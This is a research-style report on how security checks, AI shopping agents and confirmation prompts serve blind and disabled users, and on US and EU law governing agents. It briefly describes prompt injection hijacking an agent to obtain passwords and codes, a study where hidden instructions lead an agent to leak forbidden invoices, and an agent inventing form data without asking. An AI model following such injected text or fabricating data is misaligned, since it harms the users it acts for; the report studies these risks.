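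Attackers use the accommodations too. hCaptcha writes that abuse by bot operators "inevitably occurs when a11y options are available", but doesn't say how much of its accessible traffic is fraudulent. This abuse may explain the limit on daily use and the need to renew the cookie, since the scheme requires no proof of disability and is open to anyone with an email address.

Jain and colleagues report that by 2017, researchers had passed more than 90% of Google's audio tests using Google's own speech recognition. An attacker can choose the audio test if it is easier than the pictures. W3C reports that Google's reCAPTCHA v2 now sometimes withholds the audio test and tells the visitor that her computer or network "may be sending automated queries". This leaves a blind visitor with only the picture test, which she can't use.

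These cases show that attackers can exploit accessible alternatives and that suppliers respond by restricting those alternatives, but not how common the abuse is. Without that figure, nobody outside the companies can judge how many programs a restriction stops for each blind person it turns away.

Some disabled people have paid to avoid CAPTCHAs. AbilityNet, a British charity, described a Firefox add-on called CAPTCHA Be Gone that cost $3 a month and solved a CAPTCHA after one keystroke. AbilityNet's writer suspected that the service employed people to solve them. To a website, a blind subscriber would have looked much like a spammer who paid for the same kind of help.

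A register of disabled people could reduce abuse of the accommodations, but W3C notes that disabled people and their organisations usually strongly oppose the idea, partly because of the stigma. W3C makes an exception for services that people join by choice, such as Bookshare, an American library made for people who cannot read ordinary print, whose readers disclose a disability to use it. Shoppers on a register would be disclosing a disability just to use the same shops as everyone else.

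### Selfies, documents and fingerprints

Many banks and government services now ask new users to photograph an identity document and then take a selfie. Software compares the faces in the two images. Users may also have to blink or turn their heads to show that they are not holding up a photograph.

To photograph an ID card, a blind applicant has to line it up inside an on-screen frame without seeing either, and an error message about glare or blur helps only if her screen reader reads it aloud. Someone with a tremor may not be able to hold the phone still. Hecks notes that face and other biometric checks can also fail for people with facial differences or a limited range of movement. Published pass rates for disabled people are much harder to find for these checks than for audio CAPTCHAs, so it is difficult to say how many people the checks turn away.

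Identity checks can have more serious consequences than a lost grocery order. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026) examines the checks that blind and low-vision people face in American government services, including those that pay benefits. It describes earlier observational research on how they log in to computers, phones and websites. Participants lost a lot of time, met error messages they could not read, and devised elaborate workarounds. Some kept their passwords in unprotected text files because a screen reader could read them easily.

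That workaround shows how inaccessible security checks can make accounts less secure. A strong password gives little protection if anyone who opens the laptop can find it in a file. The bank would see only a correct password and might conclude that its check was working.

Fingerprint readers take less effort than typing, and W3C considers well-designed biometric checks reliable, with little to remember. But fingerprint readers exclude people without usable fingers and cannot always read the worn fingerprints of older people. W3C therefore wants users to have a choice of unrelated biometrics, such as face or fingerprint recognition. Voice recognition could be a third option, but it would work very badly for a deaf person who does not speak or a man whose speech becomes unclear when he is tired.

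Letting customers choose how to verify their identity need not make their accounts less secure, as long as each method is strong. But if a bank adds an easy security question for disabled customers, a thief will use that question to get into the account.

### Codes that expire

One-time codes are the identity check online shoppers meet most often. Services send them by text or phone call, or an app on the customer's phone generates them. W3C points out that sending codes only by phone call excludes deaf people, and sending them only by text excludes people who have no phone on which they can read messages.

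Some services phone the customer with a recorded message that asks her to press a key. A blind person has to find the key with her phone's screen reader while the recording repeats its instructions through the same speaker. W3C describes this problem with Webex, an online meeting service. *Broken Access*, a paper on newer login methods, concluded that the two-factor and passwordless systems now in use fail to balance accessibility and security for blind people.

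Time limits cause a different problem. Codes from an authenticator app typically change every 30 seconds. Suppose a switch user enters a six-digit code on a keypad that highlights ten digits in turn, one per second. He waits an average of 5.5 seconds for each digit, or 33 seconds for the whole code. Even if he starts the moment a new code appears, it will usually have expired before he finishes. Some services accept the previous code for a short while, which may be just enough, but a single mistake would use up the extra time.

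The time limit stops a thief from using an old code, but making the user type the code serves much less purpose. Hecks recommends letting the phone fill in the code automatically, or sending a notification that the user approves with one press. Either would let the switch user prove that he has his phone without having to type a code before it expires, though he should still be able to tell which login or payment he is approving.

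An assistive agent on his phone could also copy the code for him. This would remove the barrier but weaken the check, because the code is supposed to come from something a thief with his password does not control. If a prompt injection took over an agent that could use his saved password and read his codes, the attacker would have both. It is safer for the phone itself to fill in the code automatically, because this spares him the typing without giving the agent the code.

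## Whether confirmation prompts protect people who cannot easily check the agent's work

Unlike a bank's security code, a confirmation prompt has no right answer that software can check. The agent goes ahead as soon as the user says yes, so the prompt protects them only if they notice that something is wrong.

Some recent studies measured how often agents make mistakes on the tasks blind people give them, but not how many of those mistakes the users caught at a confirmation prompt. Other studies measured how often people approve actions they should have refused, but these do not mention disabled participants. Any estimate of how well prompts protect blind users has to combine results from both.

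### What agents got wrong for blind and low-vision users

Kodandaram and colleagues collected 1,258 commands from the eight blind people who tried their prototype agent for three weeks in twelve Windows programs, such as Word, Excel and Zoom. GPT-5, the model behind the agent, completed 52.5% of the commands and partly completed another 34.3%. On the remaining 13.2%, it made no progress, got stuck in a loop or produced a wrong result. The researchers ran the same commands through four other models, and all of them completed fewer. The best of the four, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 48.5%.

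These figures provide little evidence about the tasks for which a prompt would be most useful, because some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped giving it a type of task after it failed a few times.

A half-finished task can be hard to notice without looking at the screen. In about a fifth of GPT-5's partial completions, the agent lost one of the user's conditions. For example, when told to change the font to Arial and the size to 14, it sometimes changed only the font. In another task, saving a document as a PDF, the agent found the export menu and picked the right format but never pressed Save.

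In interviews afterwards, participants wanted the agent to explain what it planned, ask for missing information, and check with them before it deleted content, changed settings or handled sensitive data. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." This is good evidence that blind users want prompts, but it doesn't show that prompts would have helped them catch the missing font size.

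Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues compared people with an agent on the same 60 computer tasks. Sighted participants completed 99% of the tasks, in 92 seconds on average, and blind and low-vision participants completed 85%, in 211 seconds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working with a mouse, a keyboard and a full view of the screen, completed 78.3% and took 325 seconds, so it was slightly less successful than the blind and low-vision group and slower.

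The researchers also tested the agent under some of the limits that disabled users face. Its success rate fell to 41.7% with only a keyboard and to 28.3% with the view magnified to 150%. These are the agent's success rates, not those of disabled people. The 28.3% figure is doubtful because the paper's breakdown by type of task lists only two successes out of 60, or about 3%.

The keyboard result shows a difficulty in designing agents for blind users. They would find it easier to follow and take over from an agent that navigated by keyboard, as they do, but this model was much worse at using the keyboard.

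Blind participants in the study also checked for their own mistakes. They waited for the screen reader to finish speaking before they went on, and often repeated an action to make sure it had worked. Sighted participants rarely did this, because they could see the result. A blind user who hands the task to an agent no longer makes these checks, and may have only the confirmation prompt to replace them.

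In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired*, Shin, Oh and colleagues (2026) studied voice shopping with twelve Korean adults who were blind or nearly blind. The participants used Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, on the shopping site Naver. A researcher typed in what they said so that speech recognition errors would not interfere. Participants could comfortably compare about three products at a time. They repeatedly asked the agent to double-check before it put something in the cart, since they could not look back at a spoken answer. They also worried that the agent might describe a product wrongly and that they would have no way to find out.

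The study did not include payment, so it cannot show whether the double-checks would have prevented a bad purchase. Shin and colleagues note that all the participants lost their sight after birth, and that people blind from birth may want different information from a shopping agent.

In the smallest study, *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026) watched one man, a 31-year-old computer engineer with very low vision, use Perplexity's Comet browser by voice. The most worrying mistake in any of the studies happened on a government website, where Comet filled in a form with invented data and did not ask him about it. On a shopping site, it chose an option for him without telling him he had a choice. During a long silence, he could tell from a coloured animation at the edge of the page that Comet was still working, but a blind user would have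 missed it. He remained optimistic about such browsers. A single session can't show how often Comet invents data, but it shows that a product already on sale did so in May 2026.

Agents also make choices without users knowing there was a choice. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) had four blind or low-vision people use an agent for a week. In 13% of the tasks it could carry out, several options fitted the request equally well and the agent picked one. A participant who asked for the cheapest sparkling water got one of several at the same price, and was not told that the others had different flavours or better ratings. Another 19% of tasks needed details that the user had not given.

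Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when it detects a choice of this kind and offers the options in a form that works with a screen reader. Ten blind or low-vision people completed more tasks with Morae than with Operator or a version of Morae that never paused, and their choices fitted their preferences better. This is the most direct evidence here that a question from the agent helps people who can't see the screen. But the finding may not carry over to confirmation prompts, because any honest answer helps when Morae asks which drink the user wants, while the easy answer to whether the agent should go ahead may be wrong.

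Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. Since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have released several generations that finish longer tasks. Today's agents would probably complete well over half of the 1,258 commands, so the 52.5% is best read as a record of what blind people got from an early agent. The same types of mistake are likely to persist, because even a very capable agent has to guess when the user leaves something out.

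### Mistakes that a prompt cannot catch

A confirmation prompt cannot catch a step that the agent omits. When the prototype failed to press Save, the user had nothing to approve, so she could have answered every prompt correctly and still had no PDF. Software can catch this error by checking afterwards that the file exists, without asking her anything.

When an agent drops part of a request, the mistake is easier to catch, but only if the prompt repeats what the user originally said. For example, a user who asked for Arial in size 14 would reasonably say yes to "Change the font to Arial?" She can hear the mistake if the agent adds that she also asked for size 14 and that it has not changed the size.

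A prompt could stop an error like Comet's invented data, but a general question such as "Submit the form?" would not have been enough. Before the form reached the government office, the man would have needed to hear the name, date and address that Comet had entered. Listening to every entry on a 30-field form takes a while.

### How often people approve what they should refuse

The best-documented example of approval fatigue comes from programmers, who have used agents heavily for longer than most people. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Users of Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, approve 97% of its prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these prompts concern harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't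 prove that users are careless.

Anthropic commissioned a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one confirmation prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automatic reviewer stopped 89% of the same commands.

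Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making automatic review the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers also worked in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences, and they might have been more careful with their own files. Low stakes don't explain the decline over a session as easily, since the stakes were equally low at the start.

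Reports from real use suggest that people also turn prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how the command would affect the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that people who approve repeatedly may do so out of habit, fatigue or a wish to keep moving, rather than growing trust in the agent.

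Programmers still read some prompts. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for single actions. They may often just want a different plan, but they must have read it to know that. Users care about what a plan describes, but a single command may mean little to them even if they read every word.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) provides the closest evidence for the case of a blind woman's grocery order. Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised an imaginary agent through a day of email, a trip to the airport and some follow-up work. The agent proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other seven went beyond anything the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

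One group had to approve or refuse every action, and they approved the seven unrequested ones 40.3% of the time. Twelve of the 34 people let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Thirty approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would have welcomed, but without that call the approval rate was still 32%.

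Yan also tested standing permission. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule always allowed the action, always forbade it or made the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but when the agent did ask about an unrequested action, people in this group approved it two-thirds of the time. Overall, the rules blocked fewer unrequested actions than approval of every step did. The reason is unclear, partly because some participants joined this group after random assignment had ended. Still, showing people fewer prompts may not make them pay more attention.

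### Whether a more informative prompt helps

A user may also approve a harmful action because the prompt leaves out what makes it harmful. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoices into the report. The agent then asks her permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The file and the recipient both look right, and the prompt doesn't show that the report contains the invoices she had forbidden the agent to send.

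They showed 80 volunteers twelve requests each, six safe and six unsafe, with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original instruction and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
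| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Better information in the prompts clearly helped, and most of the improvement came from adding facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but a difference of that size could have arisen by chance. The fuller prompts took about twice as long to answer, and people found them more demanding.

Volunteers in this study refused 45% of unsafe actions even with the shortest prompt, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6%. One likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers reviewed were unsafe, which gave them cause to be suspicious. In ordinary use nearly every request is safe, and a user who has heard 40 safe ones expects the next to be safe too. An agent's maker probably can't count on refusal rates as high as those Hossain and colleagues measured.

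Hossain and colleagues, Yan and Anthropic describe their participants without mentioning disability. Blind users could well do worse than these people. The volunteers had a prompt designed for reading on a screen, where they could quickly look back from the consequence to the event that caused it. A screen reader presents the same history as a long list, and the crucial line may come two minutes before the question. But blind participants in the 60-task study checked their work more than sighted ones did, and they might do the same with a prompt. An inexpensive test with blind users and a known number of planted errors would show whether they do worse.

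### What ten prompts cost

To answer a confirmation prompt, a person has to understand it, decide, and enter a response. For someone who uses a switch or spells out words on a communication device, entering the response can take longer than deciding.

Many switch users choose items from a grid. A highlight moves down the rows until the user presses the switch, then along the chosen row until they press it again. The speed depends on how long the highlight rests on each item, as *Autonomic responses to correct outcomes and interaction errors during single-switch scanning* explains, and people who need more time to react need a slower highlight.

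*A click-based electrocorticographic brain-computer interface enables long-term high-performance switch scan spelling* gives a precise measurement of clicking speed, though with unusual equipment. A participant with a brain implant clicked by trying to make a grasping movement, and made a median of 10.7 to 11.6 correct clicks a minute while spelling, or one every five seconds or slightly more.

Spelling is slower still. *Alternative communication systems for people with severe motor disabilities*, an older survey, puts communication by switch scanning at about one to two words a minute. It also gives a formula for the average time to produce a word, T = C × L × t, where C is the number of units in the word, L is the number of actions needed to select each unit, and t is the time per action. At two clicks a letter and five seconds a click, spelling "yes" takes 3 × 2 × 5, or 30 seconds. If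 the user's grid has a ready-made "yes", C falls to one and the answer takes ten seconds.

The table uses these figures to estimate the time for ten prompts. The rows for switch users leave out the time to read or hear the prompt.

| How the user answers | Measured speed | Time for ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Approves or refuses everyday actions (Yan) | 18 prompts in 142 seconds | 1 minute 19 seconds |
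| Judges a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 16.3 seconds each | 2 minutes 43 seconds |
| Presses a switch once | 10.7 to 11.6 clicks a minute | About 55 seconds |
| Presses a switch twice, for row and item | 10.7 to 11.6 clicks a minute | Just under 2 minutes |
| Spells one word by scanning | 1 to 2 words a minute | 5 to 10 minutes |

Screen reader users don't have a long wait for a highlight, but they do have to find the prompt and listen to it. The blind and low-vision participants in the 60-task study took 2.3 times as long as the sighted participants. If the same ratio applied to prompts, the 79 seconds in the first row would become about three minutes.

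For people who use eye gaze, the time it takes to answer a prompt depends largely on the size of the button. If a user needed three seconds to find the button and one more second of steady looking to select it, ten prompts would take 40 seconds, or 80 if each needed a second try.

An agent that asks its questions aloud may work poorly for people who talk through a speech device. If the agent stops listening after a few seconds, a person who needs 30 seconds to spell "yes" cannot answer in time. The agent might treat the silence as a refusal and cancel an order the person wanted.

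These burdens can be reduced. *Fast and Flexible Selection with a Single Switch* describes Nomon, a method that lets people write faster than with ordinary scanning. A yes-or-no question could be one of the easiest things to ask a switch user, because some people with severe disabilities have only one reliable signal and already use it to mean yes or no. If pressing the switch answered the prompt directly, the user could reply almost at once.

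Fast answers can also be accidental. At its more sensitive setting, the brain implant registered about six clicks an hour that the participant had not intended. If an "approve" button accepted clicks for ten seconds, the chance of an accidental approval would be about 1.7%. Requiring a second click to confirm would prevent most of these accidents, but it would also double the work of every intended answer.

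### When a prompt is worth its cost

If an agent never asks for confirmation, an early error can waste all the work that follows, but an agent that asks about every step saves little effort. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a mathematical model that places prompts where they minimize the expected total time people spend confirming steps, finding and correcting errors, and redoing the work that followed. One person in an early round of the study said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." In a later test with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time with prompts placed by the model than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

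The model that Zhou and colleagues built minimises time. When an agent buys things, money is also at risk, and a simpler rule covers both. A prompt is worth showing when

p × L × d > c

where p is the chance that the action is wrong, L is the loss if it goes ahead, d is the chance that the user catches the error at the prompt, and c is what it costs her to answer. The left side is the loss that the prompt can be expected to prevent.

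In an example with invented numbers, an order has a 2% chance of being wrong, and a wrong order loses $50. A sighted shopper can see the basket beside the prompt, so suppose she catches 90% of errors and answers in a couple of seconds. A blind shopper hears only "Place the order?" and has to hunt for the button, so suppose she catches 20% of errors and takes a minute to answer. If their time is worth $15 an hour, answering costs the sighted shopper about one cent and the blind shopper 25 cents.

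| Shopper and prompt | d | c | p × L × d | Gain or loss from the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sighted shopper, ordinary prompt | 0.9 | $0.01 | $0.90 | Gains $0.89 |
| Blind shopper, ordinary prompt | 0.2 | $0.25 | $0.20 | Loses $0.05 |
| Blind shopper, improved prompt | 0.8 | $0.08 | $0.80 | Gains $0.72 |

The same confirmation prompt helps the sighted shopper but burdens the blind one. An improved version that reads out the items, quantities and total helps the blind shopper too, and takes her about 19 seconds to answer.

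Either improvement would be enough by itself, but she would gain 55 cents if the prompt only became clearer and 12 cents if it only became quicker. For an order of this size, a developer with time for one change should make the mistake easier for her to hear.

The rule also gives the smallest possible loss that justifies a prompt. With these numbers, the ordinary prompt is worth showing to the sighted shopper for any loss above 56 cents, but to the blind shopper only for losses above $62.50. The improved prompt lowers her threshold to $5. If agents become ten times more reliable, and p falls to 0.2%, all these thresholds rise tenfold. Better agents will therefore weaken the case for prompts on small purchases, first for the people who take longest to answer them.

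Blind users should not get fewer prompts before dangerous actions, because their losses can be larger. If the shop's website is unusable and returning the order costs the blind shopper an extra $20 in time and help, L rises to $70 and even the ordinary prompt is just worth showing. If the agent orders almond milk for someone with an almond allergy, the error could put them in hospital. If L is $10,000, a prompt that catches only one error in five still prevents an expected loss of $40.

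The rule leaves out several things a developer would have to consider. People sometimes refuse safe actions and then have to start again. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, they refused 8% to 14% of safe actions. For someone whose muscles tire, answering the tenth prompt takes more effort than answering the first. A user who approves an order she had no way of judging may also find it harder to complain, because her approval is on record.

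An automatic reviewer takes none of the user's time and works equally well whether or not she can see, but it can't replace a prompt about a preference she never told the agent.

Finally, d depends on how many other prompts the user has answered. Suppose an agent asks the blind shopper about 20 harmless clicks before it reaches the checkout. At eight cents each, the answers cost her $1.60. If they also tire her enough to cut her chance of catching a mistake in the order from 80% to 40%, the checkout prompt prevents an expected loss of 40 cents instead of 80.

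## What the law requires of websites and agents

A well-designed confirmation prompt doesn't help a blind shopper if the shop's website blocks her agent. Whether the shop may block it depends partly on whether the law treats an agent's click as the user's act or someone else's, a question US courts took up in 2026 under an anti-hacking law. It also depends on disability law, which courts have hardly begun to apply to agents.

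### Whose act an agent's click is

Amazon (2025) complained in a letter to Perplexity that the Comet browser hid its agent from Amazon's systems and that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details. Amazon also said customers got worse service because, for example, the agent did not offer to add items to an existing delivery. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

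The dispute centred on the user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. According to SCC Online's *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Perplexity did not use the string to disclose that the agent was active, and Amazon said disclosure would have let it block the agent. Developers therefore have a reason to hide their agents from websites, even if all their customers are honest.

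On 9 March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised the access, even if its customers had. By that reasoning, a blind customer's permission would not have been enough to authorise her agent's access.

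The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026). The court threw out the order on 4 August.

According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the court first asked whether Perplexity's own computers communicated with Amazon's, and found that only the browser on the customer's computer did. It then asked whether Perplexity used the agent as a tool to get into Amazon's computers. Amazon argued that Perplexity did, because its servers chose each step. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* quotes Amazon comparing Perplexity to an arsonist who blames the postman for delivering a mail bomb.

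The court disagreed. The hacking law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and the judges held that the customer is that person and the agent is the customer's tool. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send back instructions, but the court did not consider that accessing Amazon's computers. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity gain access.

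The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. They thought that customers who got worse service through the agent would blame the agent, and that an injunction would reduce consumer choice. On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's request to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

### What the ruling leaves open

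The August ruling is good news for a blind customer who shops with Comet, but it covers only what "access" means in two hacking laws. The judges wrote that they were not creating a new legal regime for agents. Wilson Sonsini lists other claims that a website might still bring, including breach of contract, interference with its property, and bypassing a technical lock in violation of copyright law.

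Perplexity's win also depended on where its software runs. Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their customers use. ChatGPT's cloud browser, which the shopper used for her groceries, makes such a connection because it runs on a remote computer. OpenAI could therefore lose a case like the one Perplexity won, even though the two agents do the same job for her.

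In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), the law professor Eric Goldman points to a footnote in the ruling that leaves Amazon free to regulate its customers through its terms of service. Amazon soon relied on those terms when it blocked Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, in September. Customers who sent Muse to the shop saw a message that the agent's access "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon had asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse and Meta had declined.

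On 21 September Amazon also filed a new complaint against Perplexity, this time under contract law. It accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that was inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that Perplexity's servers connect to Amazon's, the factual basis of the August ruling will be much weaker.

In the comments on McCarthy's article, Goldman also asks what the ruling means for users if the agent's act counts as their own. Amazon might bring claims against them instead. Amazon seems unlikely to sue a blind woman over her groceries, but it could close her account.

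The ruling may also encourage companies to keep handovers. Perplexity told the court that customers log in to Amazon themselves and must authorise each purchase by hand, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. These steps help to show that the customer is the one acting, so a company that removed them for people who find them difficult would weaken that argument.

Disability played almost no part in the case. EFF warned in one sentence of its brief that Amazon's position would let websites forbid screen readers and other accessibility features. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argued from the needs of journalists and researchers. None of the outside groups on SCC Online's list is a disability organisation. EFF reported that the court praised its description of how Comet works, but the detailed accounts by SCC Online, Wilson Sonsini and McCarthy record no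 reasoning about disability. The judges did not decide whether a disabled customer has a stronger claim to use an agent than anyone else.

### When a business must change its rules for a disabled customer

The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990 could give her a stronger claim. It requires shops and other businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications to their policies when a disabled customer needs those changes in order to use the service. A business can refuse a change that would fundamentally alter what it offers.

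In *PGA Tour v. Martin* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled that the PGA Tour had to let Casey Martin, a golfer with a circulatory disorder in his leg, ride in a cart at professional tournaments. The Tour argued that its walking rule tested players' stamina. The Court considered the rule's purpose and its effect on Martin, who tired at least as much with a cart as his competitors did on foot. A court taking the same approach to a website's bot block would identify what the block protects against, then ask whether a particular disabled customer's agent would defeat that purpose.

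Allowing new technology can be a reasonable modification. Disney allowed wheelchairs and scooters at Disneyland but would not let a woman with muscular dystrophy use a Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle ridden standing up. It argued that she didn't need one because she could use a scooter. In *Baughman v. Walt Disney World* (2012), the Ninth Circuit rejected that argument and held that businesses must consider new devices that would bring a disabled visitor's experience closer to everyone else's. Disney could still exclude Segways for safety reasons, but only if the risks were real rather than speculative.

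The closest case on blocked assistive software is *Enyart v. National Conference of Bar Examiners* (2011). Stephanie Enyart, a legally blind law graduate, asked to take the bar exam on a computer with a screen reader and a magnifier. The examiners offered alternatives such as a human reader, but the Ninth Circuit upheld an order allowing her to use the software. The ruling is only a partial guide for shops, because the ADA's rules for exams are stricter and because an agent, unlike a screen reader, might answer the questions as well as read them.

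Other parts of the law favour the shop. A business must communicate effectively with disabled customers, but it can usually choose how. If a blind customer sued a supermarket to have her agent admitted, the supermarket might instead make its checkout work with a screen reader, which would remove her need for the agent, at least for that purchase. Offering to take orders by phone would be a weaker answer. In *Robles v. Domino's Pizza* (2019), the Ninth Circuit refused to assume that a phone line was good enough without evidence of how well it worked.

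*Robles* also established, for the western states, that the ADA covers a website or app through which customers order from a physical shop. Courts elsewhere disagree about whether the Act covers businesses that exist only online, and the Ninth Circuit has not extended it to them. The US Justice Department has taken a broader view. In a 2014 settlement with the department, the online grocer Peapod agreed to make its website and apps accessible, but the settlement does not bind other companies.

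There is little law specifically on CAPTCHAs. Blind people have brought thousands of cases about websites, but most settle, and no US appeals court appears to have decided whether an inaccessible CAPTCHA violates the ADA by itself. The general rules still apply, so a supermarket that offered only a picture test at login would have a hard time showing that a blind customer could use its service.

### The untested claim for an assistive agent

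No US court appears to have decided whether a website must admit a disabled customer's AI agent. A customer suing an online grocer would probably start with its policy of refusing automated visitors, and ask for that policy to be modified so that her agent could use her own account. She would have to show that this exception was reasonable and that she needed it. The grocer could argue that the exception would fundamentally alter its service, but that looks hard to prove, because it would still be selling the same groceries at the same prices.

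The shop's better argument is that the exception is unreasonable because the shop cannot tell her agent from a criminal's. Disney's staff, by contrast, could see who was riding the Segway. The shop's argument is much weaker if she has logged in and the agent identifies itself and works at an ordinary pace, because the shop can then link the agent to a customer and limit what it does.

Her claim would therefore be strongest against a shop whose pages don't work with her screen reader and that offers no good alternative. If the pages work well and the agent merely saves her time, she would probably lose. Someone who cannot keep track of a long form, or who finds each click exhausting, falls between these two cases. *Baughman* supports such a person's claim, because the Ninth Circuit did not require the customer to prove that she had no other way of getting around.

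Even a strong claim may never reach a court. A private plaintiff who wins under this part of the ADA gets an order against the business and usually her lawyers' fees, but no damages. Some states, including California, allow damages under their own laws.

Copyright law shows that lawmakers can explicitly exempt assistive software from a security measure. US law generally forbids people to break digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Librarian of Congress has made an exception, reviewed every three years, for e-books whose locks interfere with screen readers and other assistive technology. There is no such exception for bot blocks.

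### Europe's law and the American deadlines

The European Accessibility Act has applied since 28 June 2025. It covers products and services including online shops, consumer banking, phones and computers, and each EU country enforces it through national law. It requires online shops and banks to provide identification, security and payment functions that disabled people can perceive, operate and understand. These rules cover both the supermarket's login and the bank's approval step in the grocery order.

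The Act exempts service businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. Larger companies can refuse changes that would impose a disproportionate burden or fundamentally alter the service, but must document their reasons.

Online shops must also be "robust", which WCAG uses to mean that content works with a wide variety of browsers and assistive technologies. The Act defines assistive technology partly by what people use it for, so a general assistant could count, whereas Google Play's rule excludes general assistants. A blind customer might argue that a shop is not robust if it blocks her agent. This argument is untested, and the shop could reply that the term concerns how its pages are built rather than which programs it allows.

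The Act has no category for AI agents, so it is less clear whether the law covers an agent's own prompts. An agent built into a phone's operating system is probably covered as part of the phone. A company that sells agent subscriptions online runs an online shop, at least when customers sign up and pay. It is harder to say whether an agent that buys groceries from another company also counts as a shopping service.

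US law sets no comparable technical standard for private companies. The ADA applies to many of their websites, but the Justice Department has never issued a regulation specifying what those websites must do. It has issued one for state and local governments, which requires WCAG 2.1 at level AA. The department postponed the deadline for governments serving 50,000 people or more from April 2026 to 26 April 2027. Smaller governments have until 26 April 2028.

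The regulation also covers online services that a government provides through a contractor. If a city hired a company to run an agent for booking appointments, the city would have to make the agent's prompts accessible. If a resident instead used ChatGPT to book through the city's website, the regulation would cover the website but not ChatGPT.

### What WCAG requires of logins, time limits and prompts

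WCAG divides its rules into three levels. A is the minimum, AA is the level most laws adopt, and AAA is the most demanding. Several of the rules apply directly to safety checks.

| WCAG rule | Level | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Non-text content (1.1.1) | A | CAPTCHAs in forms for different senses, with text that explains their purpose |
| Timing adjustable (2.2.1) | A | A way to turn off, adjust or extend most time limits |
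| Error prevention (3.3.4) | AA | For legal commitments, payments and changes to stored data, a way to reverse, correct or review the action |
| Status messages (4.1.3) | AA | Messages that a screen reader can announce without the user having to find them |
| Accessible authentication, minimum (3.3.8) | AA | No memory or puzzle test at login, with four exceptions |
| Accessible authentication, enhanced (3.3.9) | AAA | The same, with only two exceptions |

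The two authentication rules first appeared in WCAG 2.2 in October 2023. They restrict "cognitive function tests", which include remembering a password, copying characters and solving a puzzle. Under the AA rule, a website may still use such a test if it also offers a way to log in without one, or if something is available to help the user complete it. A password box passes if a password manager can fill it in or if the user can paste the password.

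The other two exceptions allow websites to ask users to recognise objects or to identify a picture or other non-text content they supplied. A website can therefore ask users to select every traffic light in a grid and still pass the AA rule. The AAA rule removes both exceptions, but laws rarely require that level. A test that makes users copy out distorted letters would fail the AA rule unless the website offered help or another way to log in.

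These rules also apply only to logging in. A CAPTCHA on a comment form, or at a checkout that requires no account, can still be a word puzzle. The older rule on non-text content applies everywhere, but it permits a combination of picture and audio tests that deafblind people cannot use. WCAG has no rule on bot blocks.

The American regulation adopts WCAG 2.1, which does not include the authentication rules. A city could therefore comply with the regulation and still require residents to copy distorted letters, as long as it also offered an audio version. The main European technical standard was also based on WCAG 2.1 when the Accessibility Act took effect, though European standards bodies have been revising it to include WCAG 2.2.

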